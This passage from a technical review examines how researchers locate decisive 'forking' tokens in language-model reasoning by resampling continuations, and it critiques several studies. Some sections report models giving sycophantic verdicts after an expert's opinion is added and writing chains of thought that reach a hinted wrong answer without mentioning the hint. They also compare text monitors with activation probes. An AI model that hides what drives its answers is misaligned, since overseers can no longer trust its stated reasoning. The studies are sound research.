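Later work suggests that training on far fewer than a fifth of tokens is enough when they are chosen by their effect on the outcome. Ko and colleagues trained models to prefer alternatives to cliff tokens, which are tokens after which the estimated chance of a correct answer drops sharply. On GSM8k, training on cliff tokens that had been the model's uncertain first choice raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.6%, using 20,848 token positions. Ordinary preference training on whole solutions used almost two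 million positions and reached 83.2%. The two methods also differ in other ways, and finding the cliff tokens required sampling many continuations.

### Cliff tokens sorted by entropy

The cliff-token study allows a much more direct comparison because it includes both the entropy and the estimated change in the chance of success at each token. Ko and colleagues divided the positions at 0.056 nats, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Below this cut-off, the model's most likely token has a probability above 99%.

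| Model | All tokens above the cut-off | Cliff tokens above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 56% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 51% |

Cliff tokens are more common above the cut-off in all seven models, so entropy clearly gives some information about where the chance of success drops. But the cut-off is very low, and in three models almost half of the cliff tokens are still below it.

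The excess comes mostly from tokens that were not the model's first choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, these make up 4.8% of all tokens but 52.8% of cliff tokens, so they are 11 times as common among cliff tokens. First choices at uncertain positions make up 28.3% of all tokens and 25.2% of cliff tokens. In the other six models, tokens that were not the first choice are 6 to 17 times as common among cliff tokens as among all tokens, while uncertain first choices are 1.1 to 1.5 times as common.

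So high entropy is associated with cliffs mainly because it makes the model more likely to pick a token other than its first choice. This fits the limit set by a token's own probability, which is tighter for a first choice. Anyone explaining a particular failure should therefore check which tokens were not the model's first choice. This takes no more computation than calculating entropy.

First choices still make up a large share of the cliff tokens, from 38% in Llama-3.2-1B to 82% in Qwen3-8B. They make up 95% to 97% of all tokens.

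For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues also replaced each of the 17 cliff tokens that were not the model's first choice with the first choice, then estimated the chance of success again. It was higher in 15 cases, unchanged in one and slightly lower in one. This comes close to testing the effect of exchanging a token, but it probably overstates the benefit. The researchers had selected these tokens for their low estimates, so even a replacement that made no real difference would tend to score higher.

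### Cliffs where the model was nearly certain

Ko and colleagues call a cliff token *deterministic* if it was the first choice at a position below the cut-off. Of the 709 cliff tokens, 207 are deterministic, including 46 of the 96 in Qwen3-8B. As noted earlier, a token this close to certain can't lower the true chance of success by as much as the rule requires.

The sampling settings sharpen the conflict. The continuations used a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen3, 0.9 for Llama and 0.95 for Gemma. If one token has more than 99% of the probability, top-p at any of these values discards all the others, so the model must write that token. Continuations from just before and just after it come from the same distribution, and the true drop is zero. Under the stated settings, all 207 deterministic cliffs would be false alarms.

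Ko and colleagues don't discuss this conflict. They treat deterministic cliffs as errors that the model makes with near certainty. Noise seems the more likely explanation, and their data could be used to test this.

#### Using near-certain tokens as a control group

If the true drop is zero at near-certain positions, every cliff the rule finds there is a false alarm. In Qwen3-8B, 69.1% of tokens are near-certain, and they produced 46 cliffs. At the same rate, the other 30.9% would produce about 21 false alarms, so about 67 of the 96 cliffs would be false alarms. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 42 of 127.

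The next table compares these estimates with the earlier re-test of the first cliff token in each text. The last column shows the new drops averaged over each model's correct and incorrect texts.

| Model | Estimated false alarms among cliff tokens | Average drop on re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 0.26 |
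| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12% | 0.26 |

Models with more estimated false alarms had smaller drops on the re-test (rank correlation about −0.9), as expected if deterministic cliffs come from noise. If the cliffs were real, their drops should have been as large as the others.

Across all seven models, the estimate is about 290 false alarms, or 41% of the cliff tokens. It is rough because false alarms happen mostly where the outcome is undecided, and if near-certain tokens are rarer there than elsewhere, the true number is higher. The estimate is at least plausible, since it amounts to 0.18 false alarms per text, and the rule would produce that many in about 60 tokens where the chance of success is even.

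#### Could the settings be mismatched instead?

The conflict would also disappear if the recorded entropies didn't describe the distribution that the model sampled from. Six cliff tokens, three from Llama-3.2-3B and three from Gemma, are a small sign of such a mismatch, because they were at near-certain positions but were not the first choice. Ko and colleagues explain that these cases are rare because they require sampling a token with a probability of 1% or less. But with a top-p of 0.9 or 0.95, the model could not have sampled such a token.

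The entropies may come from a separate pass over the text, with small numerical differences or different tokenization. Six cases can't explain 207, but they show that the two measurements don't match perfectly. The re-test doesn't settle the question directly because it pools all types of cliff token. Sampling a few hundred new continuations before and after each deterministic cliff would settle it.

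#### What changes if they are noise

Deterministic cliffs make up a larger share in larger models, rising from 30% to 48% in the Qwen3 family and from 9% to 22% in the Llama family. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less through unlucky sampling and more through near-certain errors. False alarms could produce the same trend. A weak model often has almost no chance of success from the start, as Llama-3.2-1B did in half of its incorrect texts, and the rule can't give false alarms when the chance is that low. A stronger model's chance of success stays high enough for false alarms through more of the text.

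They also found that Qwen3-0.6B would make the same first choice at 44 of the 46 deterministic cliffs from Qwen3-8B, and that Qwen3-8B would do so at all 37 from Qwen3-0.6B. They see this as a bias shared by the model family. But two related models should agree at nearly all positions where the next token is obvious, such as the end of a word, so the agreement isn't evidence of a shared error without a comparison with ordinary near-certain tokens.

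Training on deterministic cliffs left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8k almost unchanged, at 82.1%. Ko and colleagues point out that a probability of 99.9% is hard to lower, but there may also have been nothing to correct.

### How much an entropy shortlist would catch

The same data suggest how well entropy would work as a shortlist. Ko and colleagues repeated their analysis with a cut-off of 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 90/10 choice. Depending on the model, 14% to 25% of all tokens exceed this cut-off, so it selects roughly the top fifth. These tokens include 447 of the 709 cliff tokens, a recall of 63%. Recall ranges from 42% for Gemma to 85% for Llama-3.2-1B.

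That figure is calculated as if every cliff token were real. Subtracting the estimated false alarms, assuming they are spread over the positions like ordinary tokens, leaves about 415 cliff tokens. About 390 of these are above the cut-off, so the recall is roughly 94%.

Much of this success follows from arithmetic. If the most likely token lowers the true chance of success by more than 0.1, its probability must be below 0.9, so the entropy at that position is at least 0.325 nats. Where entropy is below the cut-off, only other tokens can cause such a drop, and top-p had already removed most of the rare ones. Sampling at temperature 1 without top-p can still pick these rare tokens, and an entropy shortlist would miss the forks they cause.

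However, the cut-off has low precision. The study found an average of 0.28 cliff tokens per text above it. In a text of 300 tokens with a fifth above the cut-off, that is about one cliff token for every 200 shortlisted positions. So under these settings, entropy can exclude most of a text but can't identify the fork among the remaining positions.

These figures cover only tokens on the base path that lowered the chance of a correct answer. This partly explains the low precision, since a position where the model took the better of two decisive tokens doesn't count as a cliff. The recall might also differ for switches between wrong answers, for stories, or for models larger than those in the study, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

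#### A fairer comparison

Ko and colleagues have released their texts with the estimated chance of success at every token, so other researchers can compare entropy with all the changes in that chance, including increases. An ordinary rank correlation between entropy and the size of each change would be misleading, because noise in the estimates makes changes look larger where the outcome is undecided. If entropy is also higher there, the two would correlate even if the texts contained no real forks.

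Splitting the data avoids this. A researcher can randomly divide the 64 continuations at every position into halves A and B, and calculate the change across token $t$ separately in each half. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average in the product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Delta_t^{A}\,\hat\Delta_t^{B}\big] = \Delta_t^2$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the true change in the chance of success. Adding up these products within each band of entropy estimates how much of the squared movement happens there. If 90% of it came from the top fifth of tokens by entropy, entropy would be a good way to shortlist tokens for that model and task. The total for near-certain tokens should be close to zero, so a clearly positive total would point to mismatched settings.

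### High entropy that marks wording

The low precision means that many high-entropy positions are not forking tokens, and two results help describe what the model is choosing between there. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the reasoning. Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much of the entropy comes from scaffold, the connectives and formatting around the content. Neither result comes from resampling, so they describe the kind of choice at a position but not its effect on the answer.

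Papamichalis and Ruane used a fixed list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens. By this measure, scaffold choices drove at most 3% of the top-fifth positions in GPT-2 and the small Pythia models, compared with the 26% to 41% reported earlier for mathematics-trained and distilled models. The share also depended on the text. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 21% on reference solutions to school word problems and 35% on solutions the model generated itself.

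In the mathematics-trained and distilled models, connectives and formatting make up only 29% to 33% of the tokens at positions in the top fifth by entropy. Their average probability across all positions is 19% to 28%, so they are somewhat more common where entropy is high, but still well short of a majority. Wang and colleagues' ranking of the most uncertain words might give a different impression, because a word like "however" can have a very high average entropy and still account for few of the uncertain positions.

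Removing scaffold from the entropy calculation changes the shortlist considerably. In R1-Distill-1.5B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, ranking positions by the entropy of the content tokens alone kept only 59% of the original top fifth. Both definitions of entropy are reasonable, and only resampling can show which shortlist contains more forks.

#### Keeping only the high-entropy tokens

Papamichalis and Ruane ran one experiment in which accuracy depended on the selected tokens. They had R1-Distill-1.5B solve school word problems, deleted half of the tokens from each solution, and asked the model to answer from what was left. Its accuracy was 75.5% with the full solution, 38.7% with a random half of the tokens, and 19.9% with the half that had the highest entropy. When they ranked tokens by content entropy instead, accuracy was 52.2%.

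Part of the accuracy came from copying, because solutions often restate the answer near the end. After the researchers removed these restatements and the final sentence, accuracy was 41.2% with the full solution and 40.5% with a random unbroken half. Every method that scored individual tokens did much worse. Papamichalis and Ruane cite a similar finding by Candussio and colleagues (2026), who report that entropy no longer beats random selection once formatting and numbers are controlled for.

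This is a reason not to treat entropy as a general measure of importance, but it isn't a test of forking tokens. A token can decide which way a solution goes without containing the information needed to reconstruct that solution. A number determined by the previous line has almost no entropy, but deleting it may make the solution unreadable.

#### Connectives that do steer

Excluding connectives altogether would be a mistake. In R1-Distill-1.5B, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. When Papamichalis and Ruane repeated the measurement and included the number of tokens until the content resumes in the outcome, the figure rose to 1.01 nats. They also cite Park and Lei (2026) for experiments in which controlling the connectives selected between reasoning paths.

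None of this shows an effect on final answers. A model that writes "However" may question its result and then confirm it. In the competition solution described at the beginning, the chance of success recovered after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, so the two words may not account for the whole rise. Resampling just before and just after "But wait" would separate their effect from that of the correction.

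### Shortlisting by entropy, then resampling

High recall and low precision suggest using entropy to choose candidates and continuations to test them. Pang and colleagues do this with a procedure called rollout-based forking token detection. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. For each text, the procedure works as follows:

1. Generate the base path by greedy decoding.
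2. Select the five positions with the highest entropy.
3. At each position, put in each of the three most probable alternatives to the original token.
4. Sample ten continuations after each alternative, at temperature 0.7.
5. Calculate the share of continuations whose final answer differs from the answer in the base path. If the share exceeds 0.5 for at least one alternative, count the position as a fork.

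This takes 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 continuations per text. A full map of a 150-token text with two candidates per position takes 9,000, as calculated earlier.

The second stage should reject the choice between "company" and "company's", because the answer stays the same either way. In another text, the researchers identified forks at the choices between "transferred" and "financial", "2024" and "2023", and "different" and "consistent". The last choice practically states the answer, so it is a trivial fork, like the letters in the LastLetter task.

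#### False forks from the missing control

The procedure compares the answers sampled after a replacement token with the single answer in the base path. The base path was decoded greedily, but the continuations are sampled at temperature 0.7, and none are sampled after the original token. A harmless synonym can therefore look like a fork if the model's answer would also have varied after the original token.

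Suppose the choice of token has no effect, and each continuation has some fixed chance of disagreeing with the base path. The position counts as a fork if at least 6 of 10 continuations disagree for any of the three alternatives. The table gives the chance that the position would still count as a fork.

| True share of continuations that disagree | Chance of a false fork |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 14% |
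| 40% | 42% |
| 60% | 95% |

The last row is realistic when greedy decoding leads to a less common answer, as it did with Mia Sara and Robin Tunney. The task has only two answers, "yes" and "no", so the base path can easily end in the minority answer for a difficult pair of figures.

Adding the original token as a fourth option would solve this. If 60% of the continuations disagree after the original and 60% after the alternative, swapping the tokens changed nothing. But ten continuations per token are too few to compare the two shares, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.22. With 64 continuations for each of four tokens at five positions, the procedure would take 1,280 continuations, still a small fraction of a full map.

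#### What the shortlist can miss

Five positions make up less than 2% of a 300-token text, compared with the roughly 14% to 25% of tokens that contained most of the probable real cliffs. If a text has five choices between synonyms at 0.69 nats, a decisive 80/20 choice at 0.50 nats will not reach the second stage. The threshold of 0.5 excludes other forks, such as one where an alternative token raises the share of different answers from 10% to 40%.

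The procedure also has no minimum probability for the alternatives. At a position with two likely tokens, the second and third alternatives may be very unlikely, like "coconut" in the story about Billy, so they can't show that the position is a fork.

An entropy cut-off based on the definition of a fork would be safer than a fixed number of positions. For alternatives with a probability of at least 5% on a greedy path, that cut-off is 0.198 nats, as calculated earlier. In Ko and colleagues' texts, 17% to 28% of tokens exceeded a nearly identical value. If greedy solutions are similar, a researcher could skip roughly three quarters of the positions without missing any fork of this kind. The share of positions that could be skipped would be smaller for long reasoning at temperature 1. In Wang and colleagues' sample, a fifth of the tokens were above 0.672 nats and only half were below 0.01,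 so the share above 0.198 could be from 20% to 49%.

#### What Pang and colleagues found

The researchers used their procedure to compare training methods on the full test set. When the model was trained first on explanations written by people and then by reinforcement learning, the most frequent forks were task-related words such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". After reinforcement learning alone, they were mostly general words such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible".

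Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations taught the model how to approach the task. For the comparison with entropy, the more interesting result is that so many connectives passed a test based on answers, which is the most direct evidence here that connectives can be real forks. Without a control, though, it is uncertain how many are. A model that answers less consistently would produce more false forks, and many of these would be connectives because the shortlist was chosen by entropy.

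The same two-stage approach would suit systems that branch a text to explore other solutions. In the worked example from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, sampling a few continuations from each candidate position would probably have shown that six of the ten branches weren't needed.

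## Checking a located fork and reading it correctly

A search for forks may find nothing, because many texts don't contain one. If it finds one, resampling has measured only a change in how the model's continuations end. Calling the token a mistake, or saying the model made a decision there, requires further evidence.

### How often a step is decisive

Du and colleagues counted the decisive steps in reasoning about mathematics problems. They took 30 problems from each of six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, the AMC 23 competition and the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote ten responses to each problem, or 1,800 per model. For most of the study, the researchers switched off thinking mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. To limit computation, they used it only with the 1.7B model on GSM8K and two of the AIME competitions.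 They also left out the 19% of those responses that had more than 600 steps.

They sampled 50 continuations at every step, with temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. They call a step *consequential* if it passes the PELT-based test described earlier, which requires a 95% probability that the chance of the original answer, whether right or wrong, changed by more than 0.1.

With thinking mode off, about 2% of the 1.7B model's steps were consequential (2.3% on AMC 23 and 1.8% on a held-out sample from the other benchmarks). With it on, the share was about 0.5%. Much of this difference comes from response length, since responses have dozens of steps without thinking mode and often hundreds with it. The number of consequential steps per response fell less, from about 1.3 to 0.8, though those two figures come from different mixes of benchmarks. All of these figures are probably too low, because the method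 discards any jump that it can't tie to a single step.

Without thinking mode, the steps that were most often consequential were self-checks and expressions of doubt in correct responses, and the statement of the final answer in incorrect ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. Such a fork is real but explains little, like the forks at letters in the LastLetter task.

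Harder benchmarks had more forks. Nearly every AIME response contained at least one consequential step, while many GSM8K responses contained none.

### Maps with no fork to find

Du and colleagues sorted whole maps into six patterns. They call the chance of an answer *high* at a step if at least 32 of the 50 continuations reach it. At 32, the lower end of the 95% interval is just above one half.

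| Pattern | What happens to the chance of the answer |
|---|---|
| High throughout | It is high at every step |
| Never high | It is not high at any step |
| Sudden climb | It becomes high by the end, and one step covers at least half of the climb |
| Gradual climb | It becomes high by the end, but no step covers half of the climb |
| Dip and recovery | It is high at the start and the end but not all the way through |
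| Reached high but ended low | It is high at some point but not at the end |

A map that shows either of the first two patterns may have no fork. For example, Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in 30 incorrect AIME solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, in which the estimated chance of success never reached 0.05.

The next table shows how thinking mode changed the patterns. The first row covers all responses from the 1.7B model. The other rows cover only incorrect responses and track the probability of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. In those rows, the column without thinking mode gives the range across all three model sizes.

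| Pattern | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer likely at every step | 24% | 61% |
| Wrong answer likely at every step | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb to the wrong answer | 39–46% | 59% |
| Sudden climb to the wrong answer | 48–56% | 24% |

The rise from 24% to 61% came almost entirely from problems on which the chance of success had never been high. Leaving out the longest responses may have inflated the 61%, since long responses tend to come from hard problems. Even if none of the missing responses had this pattern, the share would be about 49%. Without thinking mode, the share also rose with model size, but by less, from 25% at 1.7B to 39% at 8B.

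Du and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that thinking mode and scale help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The chance of success at the first step is the chance that the model will be right *after it has done all its reasoning*. A model that needs 300 steps of calculation and never makes a mistake will have a 100% chance of success at every step, even though it couldn't have given the answer at the start. The result shows that success became predictable from the start, but not that the reasoning was unnecessary. Forcing the model to answer at the first step would help to show whether it needed the reasoning.

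A map that counts as a gradual climb may still contain forks, because "gradual" means only that no single step accounts for most of the rise in the chance of a wrong answer. If three steps each raise that chance by 0.3, the map counts as gradual even though it contains three large forks. Thinking mode also divides the reasoning into more steps, so each step tends to account for less of the climb.

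If the chance does rise smoothly, no single step is decisive, but PELT tends to place a false jump somewhere in a short ramp. The raw estimates on both sides of a reported jump will often show whether it is false, because the chance is level before a real fork and level again after it, whereas on a ramp it rises throughout.

#### When the prompt has already settled the answer

A map can also be flat because the decisive words are in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7B model, in thinking mode, 100 posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where a strong majority of other users had said the writer was in the wrong. In a second version, they added a sentence saying that an expert thinks the writer is not in the wrong.

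The model sided with the author in 37 cases without the expert's opinion and in 95 cases with it. The share of its responses that contained a consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the opinion was included. In one response with the opinion included, the model weighed arguments for both sides at length, but the chance of its final answer was close to 100% throughout.

Every continuation keeps the same prompt, so resampling within the response cannot reveal the effect of the added sentence. The researcher has to change the prompt and compare the maps to find it.

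### A hint that works without a pivot

Macar and colleagues traced the influence of a hint through a model's reasoning. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hinted answer was always wrong. The model answered each question 100 times in each version, and the researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

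They then transplanted the reasoning as follows:

1. Cut off the chain of thought after a given sentence.
2. Place the part before the cut under the same question, but without the hint.
3. Sample 100 continuations and count how many give the hinted answer.
4. Repeat this for every sentence in the text.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part got longer, although nothing in its prompt now favoured that answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a spike at any one sentence. In their slides, Macar and colleagues summarize this as "no single pivot point".

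The shape of the rise is the new information, since the rise itself is expected when the researchers picked texts that ended in the hinted answer. If a text has 60 sentences and the rate goes from 10% to 90%, the average sentence adds only 1.3 percentage points. With 100 continuations per position, the standard error of a difference between neighbours can be as large as 7 points, so no single sentence's contribution would be visible, but the overall rise would be clear.

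The individual curves are better evidence for a gradual rise than the summary over all 40 questions. A median over many texts would look smooth even if every text had one sharp jump, as long as the jumps came at different places. Running change point detection on each curve would show how many contain a jump.

Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. They think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They contrast this with the view that a model picks the answer first and then invents a justification, though they accept that their results partly fit both. The transplant can't fully separate the two explanations, because it measures how strongly a piece of reasoning sways a model that hasn't seen the hint, and a justification written for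 an answer chosen in advance could also become more convincing sentence by sentence.

Either way, someone looking for the one sentence where a chain of thought goes wrong may not find it. The experiment also shows how much a map depends on the prompt used for the continuations. If the hint had stayed in the prompt, the hinted answer would have been more likely from the start, and the map would have shown a smaller rise.

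### Why the text doesn't reveal its forks

Decisive steps are hard to spot even by careful reading, which is why finding them takes thousands of continuations. Du and colleagues give an example. While solving a competition geometry problem, a model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This didn't change the chance that it would reach its final answer. About 85 steps later, it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The model had given the point's position a wrong sign, and this step led it to find the mistake.

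The second remark is more specific, but a model can make an equally specific suggestion about a point that it placed correctly, and that would probably achieve nothing. To tell whether a suggestion matters, a reader has to know where the mistake is and how likely the model was to find it anyway, because a step that the model would nearly always have written can't change the outcome much.

#### Judges and critics

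Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could pick out the consequential steps. Their *judges* were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and no special training. Each judge was given the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step from it, and rated how much that step had changed the chance of the final answer. The *critics* were the same four models after training on the resampling results from most of the responses.

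The main score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows what share of the flagged steps are consequential as a judge flags more steps. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 because about 2% of steps are consequential.

Since the correct labels also come from noisy estimates, even a perfect judge would score below 1. To estimate a realistic upper limit, the researchers split the continuations into two halves and measured how well one half predicted the labels computed from the other. This *noise ceiling* was about 0.6. The best judge scored only 0.065 on held-out responses and 0.080 on AMC 23, a benchmark the critics hadn't trained on.

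Training helped, but mostly with incorrect responses:

| Score | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest, 55% to 72% were consequential in incorrect responses and 8% to 29% in correct ones. A critic could therefore help choose which steps of a wrong answer to resample first, but it would miss most of the steps that led a model to a right answer.

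The gap may arise partly because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the statement of the final answer, which a critic can recognize without understanding the reasoning. The gap also depends on which outcome is measured. When Du and colleagues recorded whether the answer was correct, instead of whether it matched the original one, the critics scored lower overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones.

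Larger critics were hardly better than small ones at predicting the original answer. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the text itself contains little usable information about a step's importance. That is plausible, but all the critics came from one model family and were trained on the same limited data.

#### Human readers

People also struggle with a related task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 participants read reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B about school word problems. They had to say which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change a given later sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

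One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Deleting the earlier sentence that stated the sprint distance made no difference to the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did.

This test measures something different from a resampling map. The researchers recorded the model's next sentence, not its final answer, and the models wrote greedily, so a small change in the probabilities could alter that sentence. The result shows that readers are poor at guessing what a model's next sentence depends on, but it doesn't directly show that they would be as poor at finding forks.

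The résumé experiment in *Thought Branches* gives a more direct example. For four of the eight résumés, Macar and colleagues list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the five sentences that most raised the rate of "yes" decisions, by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. A reader would expect the sentence to lower that rate, because it sounds like a step towards rejecting the candidate. Effects this small may be noise, but they don't show the expected drop. Perhaps the rate fell earlier, when the model noted how senior the candidate's previous jobs were.

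### Four ways to misread a map

#### A fork need not be the error

The solution in which Qwen3-4B recovered after writing "But wait" contained two cliff tokens. The chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one and from 0.44 to 0.16 at the other. Ko and colleagues point out that the model's arithmetic mistake, a wrong value of 443, occurred at neither token.

Noise is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.69 to 0.34, which is about 4.2 standard errors. The other drop is about 3.6 standard errors, which could occur by chance in a text with thousands of tokens.

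A fork may not coincide with an error, because the chance of success already accounts for later mistakes. Suppose a model chooses a valid but laborious method and then makes a mistake in 60% of continuations. The chance of success falls when it chooses the method, although nothing it has written is false. A false statement may also cause no drop if the model nearly always notices and corrects it. To find the error, someone still has to check whether each step is true.

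#### A step without a shift may still be necessary

A necessary step doesn't shift the outcome if the model would always have written it. In the study of human readers, for example, the models solved every word problem, so a map of the final answer would be almost flat. But a model can't work out James's weekly distance without multiplying the three numbers, either in the text or in its internal computation.

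A researcher can test whether a calculation is needed by forcing the model to answer just before it, or by replacing its result with a wrong number and checking whether the model uses that number. However, the model may correct the wrong number.

#### A map covers one path and one set of settings

A different response to the same question has its own forks. A map also depends on the sampling settings, so comparisons between models can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of the cliff tokens were not the model's first choice, compared with 18% in Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues attribute this difference to the model family, but they sampled Qwen3 with a lower top-p and only from the 20 most likely tokens. These stricter settings make unlikely tokens rarer, so they may explain some of the difference.

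Length limits can also distort a map. For AIME problems, the same study allowed 8,192 tokens for the base path but only 4,096 for each continuation. If a solution needs 6,000 tokens, continuations from the beginning will run out of space and count as failures, while those that start 2,000 tokens in can finish. The estimated chance of success would then rise even if the reasoning had not improved.

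#### A fork in the text doesn't show what happened inside the model

Resampling examines only the model's outputs, so it can show that the outcome changed at a word, but not whether the model's internal state had already determined the answer before the model wrote that word.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with their internal activations. Probes could predict the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could from the text, especially on easy MMLU questions that mainly require recall. Stopping the model once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, and up to 30% on the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond.

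However, Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large shift in the predicted answer. This suggests that the wording is related to the model's internal state, but only at the level of whole responses. To claim that the model's internal answer changed at a particular fork, a researcher would need to show that the probe's prediction shifts at the same position.

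### A checklist for judging a published map

1. Find out how the researchers chose the question and the base path, and whether that choice favoured undecided questions or texts with a particular final answer.
2. Check that the continuations come from the same model, prompt and sampling settings as the base path. If they differ on purpose, as in the transplant experiment, the map describes the model that wrote the continuations.
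3. Look at how the researchers recorded outcomes, including different wordings of one answer and continuations that reached the length limit.
4. Compare the size of the reported change with the number of continuations. With 50 at each of two neighbouring positions, a single comparison will reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, according to Du and colleagues. Detecting a change of 0.1 that way would take about 390 at each position.
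5. Ask how many positions the researchers tested, and how often their method finds a fork in simulated flat maps of the same length.
6. Look for a confirmation with new continuations.
7. If the fork is a single token, check that the reported change doesn't exceed the limit set by the token's own probability.
8. If the claim is that another token would have led elsewhere, check that the researchers sampled continuations after both tokens, and that the model might plausibly have written the alternative.
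9. Look at the map on both sides of the fork for signs of a gradual shift.
10. If the map shows no fork, check whether wide spacing, heavy smoothing or too few continuations could have hidden one, and whether the prompt had already settled the answer.
11. Compare the conclusion with what the researchers measured. Calling the token an error requires checking the reasoning, calling a step unnecessary requires removing or altering it, and saying that the model decided something there requires evidence from inside the model.
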